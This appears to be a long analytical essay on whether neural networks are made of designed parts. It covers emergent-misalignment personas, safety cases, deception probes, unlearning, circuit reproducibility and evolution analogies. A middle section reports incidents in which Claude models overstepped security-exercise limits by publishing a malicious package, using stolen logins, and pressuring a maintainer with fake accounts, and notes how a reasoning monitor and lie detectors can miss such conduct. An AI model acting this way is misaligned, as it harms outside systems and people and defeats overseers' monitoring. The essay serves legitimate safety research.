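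The persona is thus a kind of part, even though emergent misalignment seemed to refute the idea of separate parts. But it looks less like a module than like a loose group of tendencies that usually go together. In the same study, removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations made almost no difference, so we should not picture the persona as sitting in a fixed set of weights. Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature exactly reproduced the misbehavior of any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

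Researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the persona studies for relying on complicated and subjective manipulations of a model's internal states. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two other kinds of explanation, one based on the intentions implied by the training data and the other on the training process. It adds that nobody can yet test the accounts against one another, because the studies used different set-ups. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a training-process argument that it is easier for gradient descent to make a model bad in general than bad at one thing. This argument may be compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made persona could make the general solution easy to find.

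Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Examples of correct health advice worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. *Knowingly Wrong* mentions a study in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after harmless extra training, but prompts that resembled the original training data still brought it out. The broad and narrow misbehaviour are therefore partly separable, and a model that passes a general test may still misbehave in the narrow way.

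A model can also change internally before its behaviour does. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in their tests, but the toxic persona feature was already more active.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises, where the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret from it. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

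In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at the fictional company would regularly install a Python package whose name was unregistered. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Over roughly the next 1,300 actions, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

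It's hard to call this a hot mess, since the model kept to one plan through hours of obstacles. It doesn't look much like a hidden plan either, since Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise in any of the four cases, no cooperation with other agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making its target unreachable, and it attacked an outside system only after the command to stop failed.

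A broken part is also a poor explanation, because Mythos 5 had the ability to tell a simulation from the real internet and didn't use it. During the incident, it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and it clearly labelled outputs as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be probably real.

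Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. One change was to add strong hints that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan. The hints raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth differed in how they described their targets and in what stopped them.

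| Model | How it described the target | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet ended attempts to publish the package there |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | A permitted way to end the exercise, offered when its target went down, worked every time |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice that access was forbidden cut activity against the target from about 69 to 23 per cent of replays |

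A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It somewhat resembles the critic's idea that models lose track of information in long tasks, but the model hadn't forgotten a rule, because the original instructions never specified which systems were off limits.

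The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If whatever made it continue once also made it continue the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether the truth is closer to the first case, which is essentially variance, or the second, which is essentially bias.

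In 150 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5. If these runs were repeated attempts at a single question, which is only roughly true, Opus 5 would be more incoherent than Mythos 5 (0.69 compared with 0.18) even though it is the safer model.

Anthropic did not find one root cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found that it had probably made a mistake by leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version of the model trained on more of these tasks showed less of the biased reasoning. A gap in training that affects behavior in many situations is different from a faulty component that someone could replace.

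The case against a hidden motive isn't complete. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Some readings of its activations weakly suggested doubts that it didn't express. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

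*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the test, the model frequently attacked even where, if asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in models from other companies.

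### The tidy villain and the harmless mess

In Anthropic's four cases, the models did serious damage while pursuing the goal that people had given them. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to have a secret goal, perhaps stored in one part of the network, or to tell the deliberate lies that a deception detector is meant to catch, could miss this kind of failure. They may find neither and conclude that the model is safe. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model described the situation as a simulation, which led the monitor to rate it as having no real stakes.

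A model whose behavior varies widely between runs can still follow one plan steadily within a run, so messy behavior doesn't rule out a coherent threat. Mythos 5 did nothing unsanctioned in 34 of the 43 British runs, but in the worst of the others it carried out a multi-step attack. Even rare harmful plans matter when a model runs very often. If a model followed a harmful plan in one run out of 1,000, it would do so about 1,000 times in a million runs, and someone who wanted to cause harm could keep trying until a plan worked.

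Loose habits can also shift together. Training a model on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice was enough to move many of its habits in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* can't rule out a larger shift of this kind, because it measured models from 2025 on tasks where the researchers already knew what a good result looked like.

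## What goes wrong when a safety argument treats a network as an assembly of parts?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. Engineers usually begin a safety case for a machine by describing its parts, and developers who describe a network in the same way can assume, without noticing, that it was designed like a machine.

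### From a parts list to a failure rate

Suppose a cooling system has two separate lines, each with a pump and a valve. Each pump fails twice in 1,000 attempts and each valve once. A line needs both parts to work, so it fails about three times in 1,000. The system fails only if both lines fail, and multiplying the lines' failure rates gives nine failures in a million.

This calculation works only if the list of parts is complete and each part behaves in the system as it did on the test bench. The multiplication also requires that a failure in one line doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known ways of failing, and describes modern AI systems as lacking all three.

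Multiplication makes the biggest difference when a developer relies on several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently, all three fail together once in a million. But some failures may have a shared cause that disables all three. Engineers have a simple formula for this, the beta factor model:

chance that all three fail = ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

Here Q is the failure rate of one safeguard and β is the fraction of its failures that come from the shared cause. If β is 0.5, the chance is 0.005³ + 0.005, or about 1 in 200.

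| Failures with a shared cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of using several safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

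A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists common reasons why parts fail together: they share a design or manufacturer, an environment, conditions of use, or maintenance. Using different kinds of parts doesn't always prevent this. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant.

### Can safeguards in one network be independent?

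A developer might rely on three safeguards. Training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests, a detector looks for signs of deception in its activations, and a monitor reads its written reasoning. All three depend on the same weights, which came from the same training data, so they have far more in common than the pumps did.

One mistake could defeat all of these safeguards. In the security tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5's mistaken view that its surroundings were simulated gave it less reason to stop and misled a monitor of its reasoning. A deception detector might not have helped either, since the model may have believed what it wrote.

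Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model with a weaker one as supervisor are all easy to add to current models, but they shared almost all their weaknesses. Changing a model's internal representations had only two of the seven weaknesses, so it might add more protection than a fourth kind of feedback. But the model might still hide its aims before anyone applied the technique, or learn to deceive better because of it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on judgement rather than measured failure rates.

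Developers can also measure joint failures directly by running all the safeguards on the same attempts and counting how often they all fail together. If none of 600 independent attempts gets through, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 200. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million attempts, which would have to resemble the attempts that matter. Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates is tempting because it seems to avoid this work.

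### "We found no deceptive feature, so there is no deception"

*Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* introduces three safety case outlines by Roger Grosse, who wrote that none fully succeeds. In the one that relies on interpretability, the developer would search for "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and return to a weaker model if these features activated more than a handful of times in use. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how anyone would find them, since they should almost never activate on harmless text and current methods for labelling a feature need examples of it activating.

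Most deception detectors avoid this problem by starting from examples. Researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, often by instructing a model to be honest or to lie, and record its activations. They then train a probe to separate the two groups:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a direction that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which researchers often set so that about 1 per cent of ordinary answers trigger the alarm. They then test the detector on new examples, commonly measuring its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

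A probe's measured performance can depend heavily on its threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. They found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73 per cent.

A harder problem is knowing which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are interested in *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways to mislabel an example:

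- The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to go out and play has misled its owner, but may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be no more strategic.
- The model may be playing a part. A popular test casts it as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and its steady voice, as if writing fiction.
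- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. It may have been sincerely wrong.

Even with perfect labels, a detector could work on new cases only if the lies had something in common inside the model, according to Smith and colleagues. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no internal feature for them, because each one results from its general search for good moves. Deception might likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior without being a part of the model. Failing to find a deceptive feature therefore supports the conclusion that there is no deception only if every deception has to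 activate a feature that researchers could find.

To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked that it appeared in the models' written reasoning. One kind of model believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine word endings when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The table compares three detectors on these models and on the same base models prompted to lie.

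| What the detector examines | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training was not the only reason for the drop. The first and third detectors also did badly when the gender secret came from a prompt instead of training, so they may not suit that kind of lie. The first still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, which suggests that its threshold was part of the problem. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies visible in that reasoning.

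This selection is hard to avoid because, to prove that a test model is lying, researchers have to show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The tests therefore tend to contain lies that someone could already detect.

Detectors may also learn to recognise something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. Seven of the eight probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful. The eighth got most pairs right, but only because its scores were generally reversed. The probes were evidently responding largely to obedience, which usually goes together with honesty in their training examples.

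Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that separated truth from obedience. It passed this test and two similar ones perfectly, and did very well at spotting falsehoods from models playing flat-earthers or medieval physicians. Better examples can therefore fix a known fault. But in one model, an earlier probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still did much worse than chance on the role-playing answers, so there are probably other faults that nobody has identified. Earlier detectors have related problems. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that they often fail on new types of lie, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that they often mistake fiction for deception.

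An imperfect detector can still be useful, but mainly when it raises an alarm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is lying about its goal. A detector catches 30 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. An alarm raises the chance of a lie from 10 to 77 per cent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 7 per cent. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a weak hope, that detectors can help auditors find problems, from a strong hope, that they can justify confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well beyond current methods.

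### "We removed the dangerous knowledge"

Developers sometimes want to keep a model's general knowledge of a science while removing the part that would help someone build a weapon. They can train the finished model to do badly on the dangerous subject, or change the weights that seem to hold the knowledge. If the model then fails a test on that subject, they may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

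Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and Chughtai whose title describes the effect of one removal method as "mostly shallow". This is unsurprising, because the training loss falls as soon as the model stops giving the answer, whether it has lost the information or only learned to suppress it. The model may also store the information in more than one form, and a capable model may be able to work out a missing fact from others it still has.

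"We removed it" can therefore mean at least three things:

- The model doesn't give the information in response to ordinary questions.
- Skilled people with a stated amount of access, time and money tried to recover the information and failed.
- The information is no longer in the weights.

Tests can support the first two claims. The third requires the developer to know every place and form in which the network could hold the information, and nobody can currently establish that for a large model. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because outsiders can then work on the model for as long as they like.

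Leaving the material out of the training data is a better basis for an argument, although the model might still infer some of it. Feakins and colleagues include changes to early training among the things a safety case should cover. They criticise current AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of the finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step.

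### "This circuit is how the system decides"

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including an account of the system's "general logic". The passages of the Act that *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) quotes don't mention circuits, but a provider could offer a circuit as that account. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible accounts.

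Mahale studied the name-completion task from earlier in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to ablate a connection, how to score a circuit and where to set the cut-off for including connections. Every option came from published software. Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan and the criteria for success and wrote a summary for either outcome, so that the result couldn't influence the analysis.

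A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement. Each statement gave the layers that mattered most (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). One of the seven search methods crashed every time. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. This figure follows from how common each statement was:

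disagreement ≈ 1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + the squares of seven smaller shares) = 0.732

The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, was that the model relies on a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it relies on a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. These statements contradict each other about which layers the model mainly relies on. Mahale had decided to file a statement only if at least 80 per cent of the combinations supported it, even by the most lenient standard.

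Requiring everyone to score circuits the same way reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the statements still differed in 59.4 per cent of pairs. In half of all pairs, the two circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their combined connections.

The 73.2 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much two careful analysts would disagree, because it mixes circuits of very different sizes. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing, so an analyst would have good reason to reject them. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement as others of their size, but so did random sets of connections, because sets that large touched nearly every component.

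Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of the same size, using statements that said only whether a circuit lay in the early, middle or late layers. The statements still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs. Random circuits of the same size differed in 38.2 per cent, so the search did find some real structure. But a statement about layers is a poor basis for a legal document if there is a 27 per cent chance that another analyst would name different ones.

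Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different wiring can do the same computation. Mahale checked for this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right, and found almost no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.015). This is weaker evidence against a shared computation than it seems, because the smallest circuits were mostly guessing, and the most accurate ones made so few mistakes that they agreed on most sentences even though their errors fell in different places.

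The study covers one task on one small, old model, and Mahale writes that it shows nothing about larger models. A second test on Pythia-160m had been preregistered but not yet run. Better methods may produce more consistent statements, but whoever submits the circuit has to show this. Mahale proposes that they list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report how many lead to the same statement.

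### Audits that found a hidden objective

Evidence from inside a model has also helped people find real problems. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high ratings from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, including by exploiting its known biases. The model did not reveal this objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

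Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* credits interpretability tools for the teams' success. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data and study the model's behaviour. The team that failed had access to neither the weights nor the training data, so comparing the teams doesn't show how much evidence from the model's internals contributed on its own.

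A later benchmark, AuditBench (2026), gives auditors more models to practise on, covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Each model is trained not to admit its behaviour. Cooney and colleagues doubt that most such models hold beliefs that contradict what they say, so the models may be poor tests for lie detectors. This matters less for an audit, because an auditor who discovers that a model invents citations has found a problem whatever the model believes.

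These audits are consistent with the failures of detectors because an auditor needs only one good lead. Even a feature with a vague or partly wrong label can suggest where to look, and the auditor can then check by testing the model's behaviour or searching its training data. A developer who wants to show that nothing is hidden, however, has to rule out every place where something could be. The audits were also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because somebody had planted an objective for the auditors to find.

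### Which claims need parts?

A safety claim can rest on evidence of behaviour if it concerns only what a system does in stated conditions, but a claim about what is absent from the network, or how the network will work in untested conditions, needs an account of the network's parts.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses of this kind | The tests resemble the uses |
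| The model can't do this dangerous task | People who tried hard to get it to do the task failed |
| This detector catches most lies of a known type | Its signal accompanies those lies, for whatever reason |
| These safeguards rarely all fail together | Developers tested them together, or know that they share few causes |
| The model has no hidden goal | Any hidden goal would leave a sign that the search could recognise |
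| The dangerous knowledge is gone | Developers found every form in which the model held it |
| The system decides in this way | Rival explanations fail, and other analysts reach the same one |

The first four claims don't require the network to have clean parts, but they are limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and no set of tests covers every situation. People therefore want evidence from inside the network. The last three claims would add the most to behavioural tests, but they also depend most heavily on the designed-artifact assumption.

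A safety case can start from possible harms instead of parts. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which examined nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. For each pathway, a developer can ask what the model would have to do and what evidence there is that it can't or won't do it. Evidence from inside the network can help answer this for a particular pathway without explaining the whole model. But a list of pathways can be incomplete, just as a list of parts can.

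## How far does the comparison with biological evolution hold?

Like trained networks, organisms work well without anyone having designed them, and biologists have long disagreed about how far to describe them as sets of parts with purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. People who write about AI borrow from this dispute, sometimes to warn against treating networks as machines and sometimes to predict what goals AI systems will have. Both uses depend on how similar training is to evolution.

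### By-products

The dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on four rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space. A dome on four arches always leaves such spaces, and artists filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, called the spaces spandrels and argued that many features of organisms are also side effects of something else. A trait of this kind, which selection did not favour for its own sake, is called a *by-product*, or spandrel.

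Gould and Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some job. A biologist with this habit explains a trait that looks badly designed as a compromise with the needs of other traits, so every trait still has a purpose. Gould and Lewontin thought that in some cases the division into traits was itself a mistake. For example, they described the human chin, which looks as if it must be for something, as the result of two growing regions of the jaw interacting.

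Selecting for one trait can also change another. When experimenters selected mice for body size alone, brain size changed too, roughly according to this rule:

brain size ∝ (body size)^0.35

If the bodies doubled, the brains would grow by about 27 per cent, although nobody had selected for bigger brains.

Gould and Lewontin also complained that purposes were too easy to invent. One biologist put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were less aggressive with each trial, to the dummy and to their mates. The biologist explained that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs appear. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy, and that showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs appeared would have tested this. Other researchers repeated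 the experiment with a related species, found no such aggression towards mates, and proposed a new adaptive explanation that covered both results.

Networks have by-products too. One is the interference between features in superposition, which results from the angles between their directions, much as the spandrels result from the arches. A researcher who didn't know about superposition could easily think the false readings it causes have a function, such as signalling that a feature is absent.

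By-products can also carry information. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives the example of the "lub-dub" sound of a heartbeat, which has an intricate structure and predicts physical exertion. Someone could wrongly conclude from this that the sound helps the heart to work. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a network uses a property just because a probe can read it from the network's activations.

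### In defence of asking what a part is for

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) defended the habit that Gould and Lewontin attacked. He compared it to the study of the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Historians were able to conclude without consulting its maker that the mechanism showed the motions of the planets, because its gears would have done this accurately.

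Dennett argued that biologists have to reason in the same way. To explain why a bird lays four eggs, a biologist assumes that four is better than three or five, and works out what would have to be true about food, energy and the chicks' chances of survival. If one of these predictions fails, the biologist looks for something the first account left out.

Dennett accepted that people can always invent a plausible story, but thought they can check its consequences elsewhere. This is a good defence if the biologist sometimes gives up on finding a purpose when a prediction fails. But Dennett's biologist responds to failure by looking for a better purpose, which is very close to what Gould and Lewontin complained about.

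Dennett also asked whether Martian biologists given a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah could tell which ones human breeders had shaped. All the biologists he consulted agreed that there are no sure marks of artificial selection. A designer's intention also doesn't settle what a thing is for, since people now use old irons as bookends.

Some of the disagreement came from conflating different claims. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) distinguished three of them, and each has a rough counterpart for neural networks.

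| Kind of adaptationism | Claim about organisms | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Natural selection is by far the most important cause of how organisms turn out | Most of what is inside a network is there because it lowers the loss |
| Explanatory | Apparent design is the big question in biology, and selection answers it | The parts that produce a network's abilities are the ones most worth explaining |
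| Methodological | The best way to study organisms is to look for good design | The best way to study components is to look for their jobs |

None of these claims implies another. Godfrey-Smith thinks that the biologist Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim without the empirical one. On this view, selection might account for only 1 per cent of genetic change at the molecular level, but that 1 per cent is what matters. Similarly, a researcher can look for an attention head's function without believing that every head has one.

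Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, replies that arguments for the empirical and methodological claims rely on the explanatory claim. Selection may explain why a trait beat the available alternatives but not why other alternatives never arose. Anyone who calls this explanation sufficient has already assumed that the first question is the one that matters.

Researchers who study networks face a similar decision. They can ignore parts of a model that don't contribute to its right answers if they only want to know how it gets those answers, but not if they are worried about unfamiliar inputs, because a by-product that was harmless in training might cause harm on those inputs.

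### Counting the parts

Four decades after Gould and Lewontin's article, *Spandrels and trait delimitation* (2019) found virtually no examples of biological spandrels in the research literature. It also reports that the spaces in Venice that Gould and Lewontin called spandrels are correctly called pendentives, and that pendentives are perfect examples of adaptation. Gould had already answered a similar objection in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997), where he said that the number and shape of the spaces were unavoidable, whatever their use.

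*Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model in which human-sized brains evolve as a by-product of direct selection on the number of mature ovarian follicles. This result comes from a model, and it doesn't show how common by-products are.

*Spandrels and trait delimitation* concludes that the important unsolved problem is how to divide an organism into traits. In *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) point out that biologists would have to count traits to check whether most of them are adaptations. In one experiment, artificial selection changed the shape of a region of a fly's wing less than 0.2 millimetres across, mostly without affecting the rest of the wing. If every region that can respond to selection is a trait, a fly has more traits than anyone could count. If only things that selection has shaped are traits, all traits are adaptations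 by definition.

Claims about how many of a model's features have a clear meaning share this weakness, since the count depends on the dictionary. They are also partly circular if researchers chose their method because its features are easy to interpret.

### Tinkering and degeneracy

In the 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer, who makes something useful from whatever is lying around, whereas an engineer starts with a plan and obtains suitable materials. In Jacob's example, lungs developed from part of the gullet in fish that swallowed air.

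Like tinkering, gradient descent modifies what is already there without planning ahead. For example, fine-tuning models on bad advice strengthened a persona that they had already learned from their training text.

Tinkering can also lead to several solutions to one problem. *Degeneracy* means that parts with different structures can do the same job, unlike redundancy, which means having spare copies of the same part. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is found throughout biology. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, because different stretches of DNA can specify the same amino acid. It also describes two simulated nerve circuits from Eve Marder's research that produce the same rhythm, although their cells and connections have very different properties. Recordings from real animals confirmed that individuals with different circuits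 can produce the same rhythm.

If two attention heads are interchangeable in sentences about Mary and John but differ elsewhere, "degeneracy" describes them better than "backup". Where degeneracy is common, training is less likely to be repeatable, because different runs may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

### A circuit that used its chip in unexpected ways

A 1996 experiment shows how far an evolved mechanism can depart from an engineer's plan. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real chip. The chip was a grid of small cells, and software could set each cell's logical function and its connections to its neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined their settings.

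The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the signals, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second test signals, and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. It produced the next 50 strings by favouring the high scorers, often combining parts of two strings, and flipping an average of 2.7 digits per string. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit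 appeared to work perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many of them as possible at constant values without harming the circuit's performance. Some of the cells he couldn't fix had no path of connections to the output, so they must have affected the rest of the circuit in some other way, probably by physically interacting with neighbouring cells. The circuit's logic gates also weren't performing logic operations. Engineers normally use the transistors in these gates only fully on or fully off, but the algorithm had exploited their other behaviour.

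Anyone working from the wiring diagram would have removed cells that the circuit needed. Relying on the diagram means assuming that cells affect one another only through their connections and that every signal is a 0 or a 1. Engineers follow these rules so that they can understand their circuits, but Thompson's scoring didn't reward following them. Nothing in the set-up favoured modules either, so Thompson wasn't surprised that the circuit lacked them.

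A neural network is less likely to surprise researchers in this way, because its activations follow from known arithmetic. But every step can matter, including those that engineers added for another reason. For example, the rescaling in a transformer is mainly meant to keep training stable, yet it produced some of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

### A designed chip that looked like a brain

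A confusing result doesn't always mean that the system is disorganized. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common neuroscience methods to a processor used in early computers and games consoles. Engineers designed it, and people understand it at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. An exact simulation let the researchers record or change anything in it.

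In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be misleading to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding digits, that one game needed and another didn't.

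Another method sorted the transistors into several types according to their connections, though the chip has only one physical type. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't recover the hierarchy that engineering students learn, in which transistors make up gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic.

So even when a system has separate parts with purposes, reasonable methods can miss them, and they can also produce a neat label for a part that doesn't exist. An untidy result is therefore weak evidence that the network itself is untidy, unless the method can find tidy parts when they are there. The comparison of image-drawing networks meets this condition, because the same method found tidy parts in one network and not in the other.

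Interpretability researchers also have some advantages over the neuroscientists in this example. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can get closer to this condition by giving a language model thousands of sentences that differ in only one respect. The failure on the chip is therefore less worrying for studies of narrow tasks than for attempts to explain a whole model at once.

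### Where training differs from evolution

Evolution and training both improve their products through many small changes, but their differences affect what each is likely to produce and how well people can study the results.

| | Evolution | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random variation, followed by selection | A calculation of which way to move each weight |
| Measure of success | Survival and reproduction, in surroundings that change | A loss that developers chose |
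| What changes directly | A genome, which has to grow into a body | The weights that produce the behaviour |
| Access for researchers | Living organisms and an incomplete record of their ancestors | Every weight, at every stage that developers saved |
| Repetition | One long history, apart from laboratory experiments | As many runs as developers can afford |

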